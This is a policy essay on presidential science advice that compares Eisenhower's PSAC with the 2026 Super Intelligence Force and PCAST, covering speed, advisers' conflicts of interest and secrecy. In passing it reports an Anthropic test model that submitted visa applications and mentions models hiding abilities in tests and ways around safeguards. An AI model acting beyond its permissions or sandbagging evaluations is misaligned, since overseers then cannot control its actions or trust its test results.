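The Trump administration has given itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. On 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
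- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but PSAC had none either.

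The task force is more like the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which Kistiakowsky also chaired, than like PSAC. Its members are senior officials who run agencies, so they can carry out some of what they decide. None of its four leaders is a scientist, and they have turned for technical advice to PCAST, most of whose members come from the technology industry.

The group first met on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve peaceful or harmful purposes; and "model control and accountability". The 120 days, counted from that meeting, end on 12 February 2027. PCAST does not appear to have released the report by early December.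 Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, wrote on 3 December as though the task force was still at work.

The timetable is tight by PSAC's standards. Its panel on long-range rocket tests spent twelve weeks on one fairly narrow question, while PCAST has at most about seventeen weeks for three very broad ones. The technology is also changing. In the first five weeks after the meeting, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new leading model, and UK AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks later. Any cybersecurity chapter PCAST drafted in October would already need rewriting.

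Another part of the task force's work may do more to speed up advice. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about security breaches, hacks and ways around their models' safeguards. The leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Companies' warnings could reach officials within days, but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so officials may find it hard to punish a company that stays silent.

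### Ways to speed up advice

A government could keep a panel in place permanently, as PSAC did with missiles. Its members would already have clearances and know whom to call, so they could spend their time on what had changed. UK AISI, for example, was able to test an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the launch, because it had already built its Zero Energy test. But that test had taken five months to build, and the models beat it on first use, so a permanent body has to design its next test before it knows what the next model can do. A permanent panel may also become attached to the programme it reviews or the people who run it.

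Advisers can also report in stages. Lloyd Berkner's panel on detecting underground explosions gave officials a preliminary report in January 1959 and a final one in March. An early report lets a leader prepare, but people may remember its numbers long after the panel corrects them. The mistaken estimates of Soviet earthquakes influenced the test-ban talks for years, partly because few people could check them. An interim report on AI should therefore give the date of its evidence, name the models it covers and state which new results would change its conclusions.

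A trigger is faster still, because officials agree in advance on what they will do if a test gives a certain result. The Delaney clause was one such trigger. If an additive caused cancer in animals, officials did not have to wait for a panel to debate the dose. But they could not take account of better evidence either, and sixty years later the FDA had to act against flavourings it considered harmless. Flemming's mistake suggests that an official in a hurry may also apply a simple rule to a case it was not written for.

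AI companies have set triggers for themselves. The highest danger rating in OpenAI's safety framework is "Critical". *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August the company announced it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached this level for cyberattacks. Bilge, who works for a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had broken up the team that judged such ratings. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and launched it with safeguards. UK AISI's results supported the rating. The trigger worked as a warning, but the company that set it also decided what to do when a model reached it. A government trigger would need an outside tester to decide whether a model had reached it, and a law setting out what happens next. The trigger should also expire after perhaps a year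 unless officials renew it, so that an outdated rule does not last as long as the Delaney clause.

The other possibility is to slow the technology down. Amodei's proposed law might make companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and a government could require a similar wait before public release. UK AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. A 30-day wait from the start of testing would have let customers and Parliament read those results before the launch. It would have been far too short for a new panel to study the model, and it might have been wasted if nobody had a suitable test ready. A wait can also delay defenders who would use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, and foreign companies might not wait.

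### Does haste make advice worse?

Critics usually object that faster advice will contain more mistakes. Flemming's warning and Hans Bethe's 1958 report on test-ban monitoring both support this objection. Flemming spoke before anyone had tested most of the crop, and growers lost much of a year's income over a risk that may have been tiny. Bethe's report stated its conclusions confidently, but the next few nuclear tests undermined that confidence.

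But extra time helps only if advisers use it to collect or check evidence. The government had two years after the 1957 seizure to consider how to handle contaminated cranberries, yet it still issued an alarming warning just before Thanksgiving. The test-ban talks dragged on while seismology research was short of money. In both cases, earlier work would have allowed a better answer at short notice.

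A hurried mistake also matters less if someone can reverse it. If officials delay a model for a month and the tests find nothing, its developer loses a month of sales. If they allow the release of a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download, they cannot recall it. The cranberry growers' case fell between these two, since later tests could clear their berries but could not restore lost Thanksgiving sales. A rough answer may be enough to justify a short delay, but a permanent ban deserves a fuller study and a review date.

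PCAST could apply this to its own report by giving the task force a short paper on cybersecurity now instead of waiting for February. The paper would draw on the Zero Energy results and state their limits. PCAST could then use the remaining weeks for biosecurity, where good evidence often depends on slow laboratory work.

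## Advisers and the industries they judge

Most of the members responsible for PCAST's report on AI risk run technology companies or invest in them. PSAC has a very different reputation. In his introduction to Lester's collection of PSAC's papers, Alex Roland credits the committee with "expertise without parochialism". Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, quotes a more careful judgement from the published edition of Kistiakowsky's diary, that the scientists "seemed less tainted by particular interests and constituencies". But several of the scientists' employers did a lot of business with the Pentagon.

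### Who employed PSAC's members

A photograph in Rigden's article shows seventeen members with Eisenhower on 19 December 1960. According to the key to names in Lester, four worked for companies. James Fisk was president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and John Tukey, who also taught at Princeton, helped to direct its research. Emanuel Piore was research director at IBM, and Walter Zinn ran the General Nuclear Engineering Corporation. Robert Bacher, who chaired the panel on the nuclear-powered aircraft, was a professor at the California Institute of Technology and an associate of Space Technology Laboratories, a company that helped the Air Force manage its ballistic missiles.

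Most of the others worked at universities or research institutes, many of which depended on government money. Jerome Wiesner directed an electronics laboratory at MIT that the armed services largely funded. Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had worked on reactors for the nuclear aircraft. Wolfgang Panofsky led the Stanford accelerator project that Eisenhower had approved on the advice of Piore's panel, though Panofsky became a full member of PSAC only afterwards.

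How the committee handled these ties is harder to say. The Eisenhower Library has a folder from the science adviser's office labelled "Conflict of Interest" and dated August 1959, a month after Kistiakowsky took over, so the subject came up. The criminal laws on conflicts of interest were old and suited full-time officials better than professors who came to Washington two days a month. Congress rewrote them in 1962 and created a category, the "special government employee", for temporary and part-time advisers. In Kistiakowsky's time the main safeguard was probably informal. Members knew where their colleagues worked, and a panel had to defend its report before the full committee.

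An adviser with a stake in a decision can still give honest advice, so a better test of PSAC's independence is whether it opposed projects that the armed services and their contractors badly wanted, especially when its members' employers stood to lose.

### The nuclear aircraft, the B-70 and Nike-Zeus

The Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber because it could stay in the air for days without refuelling. The engines worked on the ground. Arnold Air Force Base's *Manned Nuclear Aircraft Program* describes a 35-megawatt test reactor that could run two jet engines continuously for 64 hours. But an aircraft would also have to lift the shielding that protected its crew. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes a mock-up of a five-person crew compartment, placed as far forward of the reactor as possible, with sleeping, storage and toilet facilities in 36 square feet. Smithsonian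 magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) discusses the danger that a crash could spread radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Commission told the Air Force that test flights would have to start from an island or the coast and stay over the ocean.

Bacher's panel had advised in 1958 that the Air Force should get a reliable reactor before it tried to build the aircraft. That year the Air Force gave the project a new mission that combined constant airborne alert, missile launching and low-level attack. The Air Force's own history, from Arnold Air Force Base, calls this a rehash of the earlier bomber and an attempt to keep the programme alive. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Air Force was still confident in 1960 that a prototype would use the hangar it had built in Idaho. By then the government had spent about $1 billion and had no aircraft. Kennedy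 cancelled the programme in March 1961. The laboratory's history says that the project's old opponents had influence with him, but also that he wanted to rebuild conventional forces, so he had another use for the money.

The B-70 was a more conventional aircraft, though an extremely ambitious one. Boyne writes in *The Ride of the Valkyrie* that General Curtis LeMay wanted the range and payload of the B-52 with the supersonic speed of the smaller B-58. Critics objected that a long-range missile could reach its target in about half an hour, while a bomber would take hours and have to get past Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Eisenhower cut the project back to a prototype in late 1959, restored some of the money in 1960, an election year, and left the final decision to Kennedy, who canceled the planned fleet. The Air Force got two experimental aircraft for about $1.5 billion. Kistiakowsky's office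 dealt with the B-70's problems in 1960, but Eisenhower already thought bombers were becoming obsolete, so he may not have needed much persuading.

Nike-Zeus is the most interesting of the three because Bell Laboratories designed it. The Army wanted the missile to destroy Soviet warheads before they reached American cities. PSAC's scientists advised against deploying it, mainly because an attacker could add decoys. With no air in space to slow it, a light balloon travels along with a heavy warhead and can look much the same on radar.

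Suppose an attacking missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Two interceptors aimed at the warhead would stop it 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.2²). But the defenders don't know which object is the warhead, so they have to fire two interceptors at each of the ten objects, using twenty to stop one missile. The attacker can add more decoys at little cost. Waiting for the air to slow the decoys would help, but Zeus was too slow to wait that long.

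Eisenhower paid for development and for tests in the Pacific, but he refused to put the system into production. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, dropped it in 1963 in favour of a design with a faster missile. A production order would have been worth a great deal to Western Electric, the manufacturer that part-owned Bell Laboratories, but a committee that included Fisk and Tukey did not recommend one. It would be useful to know whether Fisk argued for the system, stayed out of the discussion or shared his colleagues' doubts.

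PSAC's verdict against the nuclear aircraft was right, but it is weaker evidence of independence. Bombers and missiles competed for the same Air Force money, so the verdict did not hurt Space Technology Laboratories and may have helped it. Similarly, the B-70's opponents included people who worked on missiles. PSAC did keep up its resistance when doing so put the committee at risk. Rigden writes that it raised serious questions about a later missile defence system that Nixon's White House strongly supported, and he counts this among the reasons Nixon abolished the committee.

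PSAC never faced a comparable test on research funding. Most members worked for institutions that would gain from more money for universities, and none was likely to lose by recommending it. Roland conceded that members were more self-serving on this subject. So PSAC earned its reputation on weapons, where only a few members had a direct stake and the rest could outvote them.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

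Eisenhower addressed both kinds of interest in his farewell broadcast on 17 January 1961. His first and more famous warning was against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex. He had spent years arguing with armed services, contractors and members of Congress who all wanted the same weapons for different reasons, and the B-70 bomber was a recent example.

In his second warning, Eisenhower (1961) said that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". In *Eisenhower's other warning* (Physics Today, January 1977), Herbert York, a former PSAC member who had run the Pentagon's research, explained the warning much as Eisenhower had to his advisers. York thought Eisenhower meant the "hard-sell technologists" who exploited Sputnik and the supposed missile gap. They offered expensive, complicated weapons with "more engineering virtuosity than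 good sense", and accused anyone who hesitated of putting the budget ahead of the country's survival.

York knew Eisenhower and worked on the programmes in question, so his reading deserves weight, but it also exempts York and his friends. In the speech, the warning comes straight after a passage about universities, where Eisenhower said that a government contract "becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity" and that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. That passage applies to the universities that employed PSAC's professors at least as well as it applies to people selling missiles. Eisenhower may have trusted his own scientists and still worried about the system that paid them.

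By 1977, York wrote, more and more people were claiming that only weapons experts could decide whether the country needed a weapon, and that only nuclear experts could decide whether to build a power station. He thought elected representatives were perfectly able to decide such things. Many of the engineers he had in mind sincerely believed it was their patriotic duty to save everyone else, and disclosing their shareholdings would have done little to address that belief.

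### The council of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the White House announced the first members of Trump's new PCAST. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists thirteen people, twelve of them from business. The last column below is an inference from what each company sells.

| Members | Company or institution | Stake in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin | Meta; formerly president of Alphabet, which owns Google | Meta and Google build frontier models |
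| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in AI companies |
| Jensen Huang, Lisa Su | Nvidia; AMD | Sell chips for training and running models |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz, Michael Dell | Oracle; Dell | Sell computing capacity and servers |
| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Oklo; Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Hope to sell power, including to data centres |
| David Friedberg, Fred Ehrsam | Formerly an agricultural technology company; a neurotechnology company | Less direct |
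| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | No obvious one; he is a quantum physicist |

The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* puts the executives' combined wealth at more than $900 billion. If new rules slowed the training of large models, the companies of at least eight members could lose sales or see their investments lose value. A few might gain if the rules hurt a competitor more, which would also be a conflict of interest.

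For *Public advocates, private advisors*, Evans and Matthews (2024) interviewed nineteen former members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and studied how legally, organisationally and financially independent of the government it was from its creation in 1990 until 2023. They found that it depended heavily on the president, who creates it by executive order, chooses its members, can dismiss them, and has his science adviser chair or co-chair it. A 1972 law on advisory committees requires its membership to be "fairly balanced", but lets the president decide what balance means. Trump's order asks for "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026).

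Most council members between 1990 and 2023 were academics. Of the rest, about two-thirds had worked in industry and one-third in government. Evans and Matthews found that people with business careers had held a strong majority once before, on George W. Bush's council. But that council was large and still had at least ten academic researchers. Biden's had 19 among its 28 ordinary members, and even Trump's first had 7 out of 13, by Scientific American's count. The business members have changed too. Taylor notes that they used to be mostly research directors and chief technology officers, and that only two chief executives served in Trump's first term.

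Kenny Evans, who co-wrote the history, told Scientific American that PCAST's membership has always reflected the president's priorities and that this group is "about what you would expect". He is probably right, which makes the problem hard to solve with a rule about balance, because a president who wants to hear from chip makers can always find a reason to appoint them.

### Do only the builders know enough?

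The best argument for such a council is that outsiders do not understand the technology well enough to advise on it. Companies control most of the evidence about their own models, and a professor without access to it may give independent advice that is wrong. PSAC's defenders can hardly dismiss this argument. Fisk knew more about missile defence than most of his colleagues because his laboratory was building a missile defence system.

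It supports only part of the March roster, though. Of the companies in the table, only Meta and Google build frontier models. Trump left out Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), and nobody from Anthropic is on the list. Most of the other companies sell things that AI companies buy. Huang and Su know a great deal about chips, but they can't tell from that whether a model is hiding its abilities in a test. A chief executive may also know less about the evidence than the researchers who ran the test, which is a good reason to go back to appointing heads of research.

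Gold reported that the risk report will also cover biosecurity. When the White House announced PCAST's members, Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that there was "not a single biologist" among them. PCAST can bring outside specialists into its working groups, and staff at a federally funded research centre prepare much of its reporting, but the members decide which draft to approve.

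Builders would also be judging their own products. An executive who hears that a new model might help someone make a weapon has to weigh the danger against a product launch, investors and thousands of jobs. Even an honest executive could find those business concerns more solid than the danger. In October, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found founders and venture capitalists at a San Francisco technology conference delighted with the White House's light approach to regulation. They may sincerely believe this approach is best for the country, as York's technologists believed their weapons were.

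A government can learn much of what the people building a technology know without letting them make the final decision. Donald Hornig's spaceflight panel relied on NASA's briefings and still found no scientific case for the agency's programme.

### How many experts have no stake?

There seems to be no reliable count of people who understand frontier AI well and have no financial tie to it. The sizes of UK AISI's staff and the EU's panel give only a rough idea, and the 2,600 candidates for the UN panel may include many who were unqualified or owned shares in AI companies.

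The answer also depends on what counts as a tie. A salary or a block of shares plainly does. A former employee may have kept shares now worth more than a lifetime of academic pay. A university group may need a company's grants or free computing to do its research, and METR's investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models while investigating the company. The pool of people without ties may be very small if all of these count, but it is surely big enough to fill a council of 24 if only current pay and shares do.

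The hope of a future job is the hardest tie to detect, since an official need not tell anyone about it. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) follows people from the last administration who now have links to the industry. Beaty's organisation campaigns against corporate influence in government. Taking a job in AI also does not show that someone did the companies favours while in office. But an adviser who expects to need work in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the most likely employers.

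### What each remedy would cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It works best for ties that readers would not guess, such as a professor's consulting fees. It helps much less with PCAST, because Zuckerberg's role as head of Meta is already well known.

On paper, American law requires more than disclosure, but advisers can get exemptions. PCAST's members are special government employees, who face looser rules than full-time officials. Evans and Matthews found that each member received a waiver for financial conflicts, on the grounds that the government's need for their services outweighed the possible conflict. They thought the waivers helped members speak candidly and improved the advice. That view was reasonable when most members were academics. A waiver for one executive among twenty professors carries little risk, but if twelve of thirteen members were executives with waivers, almost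 nobody would be left to correct their shared bias.

Recusal, in which a member stays out of a particular decision, is also harder when many members have a stake. If Fisk and Tukey had recused themselves from the discussion of Nike-Zeus, fifteen of the seventeen members in the photograph would have remained. If everyone on the 2026 council with a clear stake in frontier AI recused themselves from a discussion of limits on new models, at least eight of the thirteen would have to leave. The two energy executives might have to leave too, and the remaining three would be Friedberg, Ehrsam and Martinis, none of whom is known mainly for work on AI safety.

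Selling the shares would remove the most obvious conflict. That is unrealistic for founders, whose wealth and control depend on their shares, so a strict rule would keep them off the council. Selling is more practical for a researcher who has left an AI company, though they could owe a lot of tax. Full-time federal officials who have to sell can usually postpone the tax, but the law excludes special government employees from that relief. Congress could extend it to part-time advisers on AI at fairly small cost.

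Paying people to do the job full time would help more. Kistiakowsky worked for Eisenhower every day and could expect to return to Harvard, so he did not need a contractor to hire him. PCAST has long been underfunded. Before 2012 its budget averaged about $600,000 a year, according to Evans and Matthews, compared with more than $10 million for PSAC after adjusting for inflation. Under Clinton it had so little money that one member, David Shaw, paid for a report on educational technology that he was chairing. Outside organisations largely paid for two later reports on ecology. Nobody has shown that the money changed those reports, but a council that relied on its members to finance a study of AI would have a serious problem.

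University experts cost less, but they have other work to do. Under Obama, the people leading PCAST studies spent tens of hours a week on them, and some academics had to ask their universities for lighter duties. If a government wants professors to advise on a field that changes every few months, it should pay their universities to release them. It should probably also pay for their computing, so they don't have to ask AI companies for it.

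Civil servants avoid most of these financial ties but can come under political pressure. Officials recently asked staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Closer contact with the White House could give its staff the kind of access Kistiakowsky had. But he had a committee of outsiders behind him, most of whom could return to secure jobs if the president disliked their advice. A junior official in a small office with no permanent head has much less protection.

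Trump could improve PCAST without dismissing anyone. His order allows up to eleven more members. If he gave all those seats to scientists with no stake in AI companies, they and Martinis would make up half the council. The new members could lead the working group on model control and question Zuckerberg, Huang and the others as witnesses.

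## Should advice be confidential or public?

Kistiakowsky's report on the war plan went to Eisenhower and a few other officials, and the public learned nothing of it for years. PSAC did most of its military work confidentially. In a 1971 interview in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, he recalled that the committee's early battles with the Pentagon took place "completely in camera". He said that hardly any scientist with access to secrets spoke publicly about such matters at the time.

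By 1970 Richard Garwin, a serving member of PSAC, was telling Congress that an airliner the president wanted was a bad idea. Nixon abolished the committee less than three years later. In *Mr. President, What About...?*, Mervis describes the dilemma behind this quarrel, which is that advice to a president has to be confidential to be useful, but an adviser's authority depends on the public accepting his expertise.

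### The case for confidence

In January 1958 Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded the Gaither report, a secret study of American defences that called for a crash programme of fallout shelters. Eisenhower refused, saying he could assemble such groups only if he kept their advice confidential. In December 1970 Nixon gave reporters a similar reason for withholding Garwin's report on the airliner.

If an official expects his advisers' criticism of a plan to appear in a newspaper, he will show them as little of the plan as he can. Advisers who expect to publish may soften a criticism to avoid a scandal, or exaggerate it to win an argument. Eisenhower was also worried about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for Communists in the government. In May 1954, Eisenhower ordered Defense Department employees not to testify about their advice to one another, so that they could be "completely candid".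 Other agencies then used the order to refuse almost any request from Congress.

Private advice can also work quickly. During the Tet offensive in Vietnam in early 1968, Kistiakowsky read that an American general had talked of using small nuclear weapons to save the base at Khe Sanh. He telephoned Killian and Rabi, and the three sent a telegram to Eisenhower, who had by then retired. Johnson happened to visit Eisenhower a day or so later. Kistiakowsky told Langer, in *Presidential Advisors*, that within 48 hours of the visit the secretary of defense had phoned each of the three to say that nobody was planning to use nuclear weapons, even as a contingency. Kistiakowsky was only guessing that Eisenhower had pressed Johnson. But the telegram spared Johnson from having to defend or rebuke his general, as a public letter would have forced him to do.

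Secrecy is also supposed to protect advisers. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) mention physicists at Columbia University who received threatening calls and hate mail over their group's work on weapons for Vietnam. Primack and von Hippel, both physicists themselves, replied that people who take part in public decisions should be willing to answer for them. Secrecy also did little to protect Oppenheimer. Many scientists believed that his most dangerous enemies were military men who disliked his advice on weapons, and those men could learn what he had advised even when the public could not.

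### Advice that nobody could check

When advice is secret, officials can give the public a false account of it. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, invited the former science advisers and the Pentagon's past and present research directors to the White House to discuss missile defence. Wiesner told Langer that they opposed the large system "to a man" and, as far as he remembered, the smaller one too. Johnson decided to build the smaller one, and Wiesner complained that McNamara then "sort of misused" their position to support it.

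Some scientists argued in public. Garwin and Hans Bethe published their case against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after getting the Defense Department's clearance with some difficulty. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Bethe said he had spent ten days on the telephone getting officials to clear the talk on which they partly based the article. Wiesner, himself an opponent of missile defence, thought the opposition had held its cost to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

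The scientists who worked privately on Vietnam achieved less. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner sent Johnson several letters in the winter of 1965–66 and got what Wiesner called "a pointed brush-off". They then helped steer a secret summer study by 47 scientists, funded by the Defense Department. The study concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not working, and McNamara used it to argue against more bombing, but he did not persuade Johnson. The scientists had also proposed an electronic barrier to replace the bombing. The military built part of the barrier but kept bombing. One of the study's leaders, who later resigned from all his advisory posts, told Primack and von Hippel that he had been "a dupe".

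Publishing the study in 1966 might not have stopped the bombing either. PSAC's work on pesticides is a better test of publicity, because the same panel tried both private advice and publication on the same department. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, the Agriculture Department told the panel that it planned to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with dieldrin, which is considerably more poisonous than DDT, to wipe out a beetle. The panel objected vigorously, but the department sprayed on schedule. Then in May 1963 Kennedy published the panel's report, which criticised such eradication campaigns. Primack and von Hippel say that this report and PSAC's later one on the environment started to turn federal policy away from such campaigns. But Kennedy's support probably mattered as much as publication, and Rachel Carson had already alarmed the public.

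### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner in 1963, and by 1971 the project had cost nearly $1 billion. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave, which people hear as a boom along a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. The airliner's final design would have made stronger booms than the ones those residents heard.

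Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner project when he took office in 1969, and Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport* describes both as unfavourable. A committee of senior officials conducted one, and its panels doubted that the airliner could compete and thought a very high percentage of people would find the sonic boom intolerable. Outside experts under Garwin conducted the other and advised the government to end the contracts and withdraw its support. The Federation of American Scientists' list of Garwin's publications dates their report 30 March 1969. Nixon approved the project anyway that September.

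Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith in American industry's ability to solve the problems. He was open about deferring to Nixon, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." William Magruder, who ran the airliner programme, told Congress there was no evidence that the airliner was likely to do significant environmental harm. He called this "the considered opinion of the scientific authorities" who had advised the government, although the officials' committee had told Nixon nearly the opposite.

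Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned Garwin's report in public. Garwin described how the government had relaxed the contract each time Boeing failed to meet it. His most quoted remark was that the airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He was comparing 125 decibels of perceived noise with the 108 that the rules allowed an ordinary jet. Ten decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so 17 decibels is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. But people judge a sound to be only about twice as noisy for every ten decibels, which would make the airliner about three times as noisy as one jumbo jet. Garwin's arithmetic was correct, but he had chosen the more alarming comparison, which is a temptation for any adviser speaking in public.

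In 1970 the House approved money for the airliner by only 176 votes to 172, and that December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Congress ended the project about four months later. Garwin's influence on this outcome is hard to judge. Primack and von Hippel thought perhaps the most effective scientist in the fight was William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran a campaign from his home against sonic booms. He used only public information. Congress was also short of money and newly interested in the environment. The documents from the officials' committee had come out in October 1969 but had little effect on that year's votes, so publication alone was not enough. Campaigners had to explain the findings to voters and keep pressing members of Congress.

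### When should an adviser speak out?

Some advisers justified their silence by comparing themselves to lawyers, who keep a client's secrets. Primack and von Hippel objected that this made Congress and the public the opposing side and left the president with nearly all the lawyers. Other advisers said that voters had elected the president to decide. Primack and von Hippel called this a theory of elected dictatorship, since it gave citizens a say only once every four years.

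Many advisers also feared losing their access. If they went public, a "yes man" might replace them, and the next decision could be worse. Primack and von Hippel took this seriously but thought advisers usually overrated their future influence. An adviser can see how hard his current fight is to win, while the later ones he is saving his influence for still look easy. Primack and von Hippel proposed that advisers warn the public about policies that threaten its health or welfare, and speak out when officials misrepresent or suppress information.

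They said they knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of their cases were campaigns they sympathised with. Even in the airliner debate, some of the science was shaky. Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, warned Congress in 1970 that water vapour from a fleet of 500 airliners could damage the ozone layer. By 1974 researchers thought water vapour might matter less than he had said and nitrogen oxides much more. He was right to ask for more study before anyone built such a fleet, but a government that acted on the details of his warning would have focused on water vapour instead of nitrogen oxides.

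### The lawsuit and the 1972 law

Congress voted on the airliner without seeing Garwin's report. Gary Soucie, the executive director of Friends of the Earth, and another citizen had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The first court ruled that the act did not apply because the White House science office was part of the president's staff. On 13 April 1971, weeks after Congress had ended the project, an appeals court held that the office was an agency covered by the act. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether any exemption covered the report, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Soucie v. David* (1971). The report was released before the lower court could decide, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (August 1971). Kistiakowsky's office had no statute behind it and might have escaped such a ruling, but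 the reorganisation that gave his successors a firmer legal footing also made their papers easier to obtain.

The delay was not unusual. Primack and von Hippel give enough dates to compare five reports.

| Report | Finished | Published | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither report on defence | 1957 | January 1973 | *The New York Times* appealed to a classification review committee |
| PSAC on pesticides | 1963 | May 1963 | Kennedy released it |
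| PSAC panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests | About 1968 | September 1969 | Senators forced its release, three days before a test |
| Officials' committee on the airliner | March 1969 | October 1969 | Representative Henry Reuss pressed for it |
| Garwin's panel on the airliner | March 1969 | By August 1971 | Soucie sued |

Members of the Gaither committee had wanted to publish a version of their report without the military secrets, and the panel on underground tests had explicitly recommended releasing its report. Presidents could hardly claim that they withheld these reports to protect the advisers' confidences. Primack and von Hippel thought the presidents were more likely trying to prevent critics from using the reports against them.

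In 1972, after two years of hearings, Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It required agencies to announce advisory committee meetings in advance, give reasons for closing any part of them, and let the public inspect committee papers. Soon about ten announcements a day appeared in the Federal Register. A lawyer working with the campaigner Ralph Nader got parts of a reactor safety committee's meetings opened just by threatening to sue.

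The law also had large gaps. Agencies could use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to close a meeting, and officials who abused them faced no penalty. By the time a court ordered a paper's release, the decision might be long past. The law seemed not to cover the National Research Council, so an official who wanted secrecy could take his question there. The council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, ran about 800 committees, almost half of the executive branch's scientific advisory system.

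### The end of PSAC

Nixon abolished both PSAC and the White House science office in January 1973, shortly after his re-election. He gave the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, who was already running the National Science Foundation full-time. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) remembered the abolition as "watching science tossed out of the White House". Some reference pages say PSAC ended in 1961, but AIP lists dozens of later members, including the physicist Luis Alvarez, who joined in its last year.

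Garwin's testimony, which people often blame, must have hurt, but Nixon did not react at once. Garwin was among the PSAC members who met the president on 23 February 1971, months after he had testified (Nixon Library, *Conversation 048-001*), and he remained a member until 1972. Arguments over missile defence and Vietnam had already made the White House suspicious of the scientists. A close team is easier to trust with secrets, and David Beckler's 1974 essay, *The Precarious Life of Science in the White House*, attributes part of the trouble to the loss of the committee's early closeness.

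Nixon had ignored Garwin's advice while it was still confidential, so silence would have preserved the committee without making him listen to it. His supporters could reasonably reply that no president will confide in a committee whose members may testify against him. The country was also worse off without the committee. In 1986 Bethe and John Bardeen called presidential science advice since 1972 "remarkably haphazard", according to Physics Today (1988). Their main example was Reagan's missile shield. He announced it without consulting the science council, which had just finished its own study of missile defence.

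### Kistiakowsky leaves the inside

Kistiakowsky moved slowly towards public argument. In 1963, when the Kennedy administration asked him to testify for the test ban treaty, he had "vague qualms" about speaking publicly, but he testified because he was supporting the government. The next year he campaigned for Johnson because he believed Johnson was the peace candidate. He stopped trusting Johnson when Johnson dismissed his letters on Vietnam, and he cut his ties with the government in protest against the war. In 1977 he became chairman of the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for nuclear arms control.

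By 1982 Kistiakowsky was ill with cancer but still giving interviews. The Harvard Crimson's *Military Hardware Should Not Be Our Policy* (1982) printed parts of one from 29 October, probably his last before he died on 7 December. In a parting editorial for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Unfinished Business* (1982), he told readers to forget the official channels and "concentrate instead on organizing".

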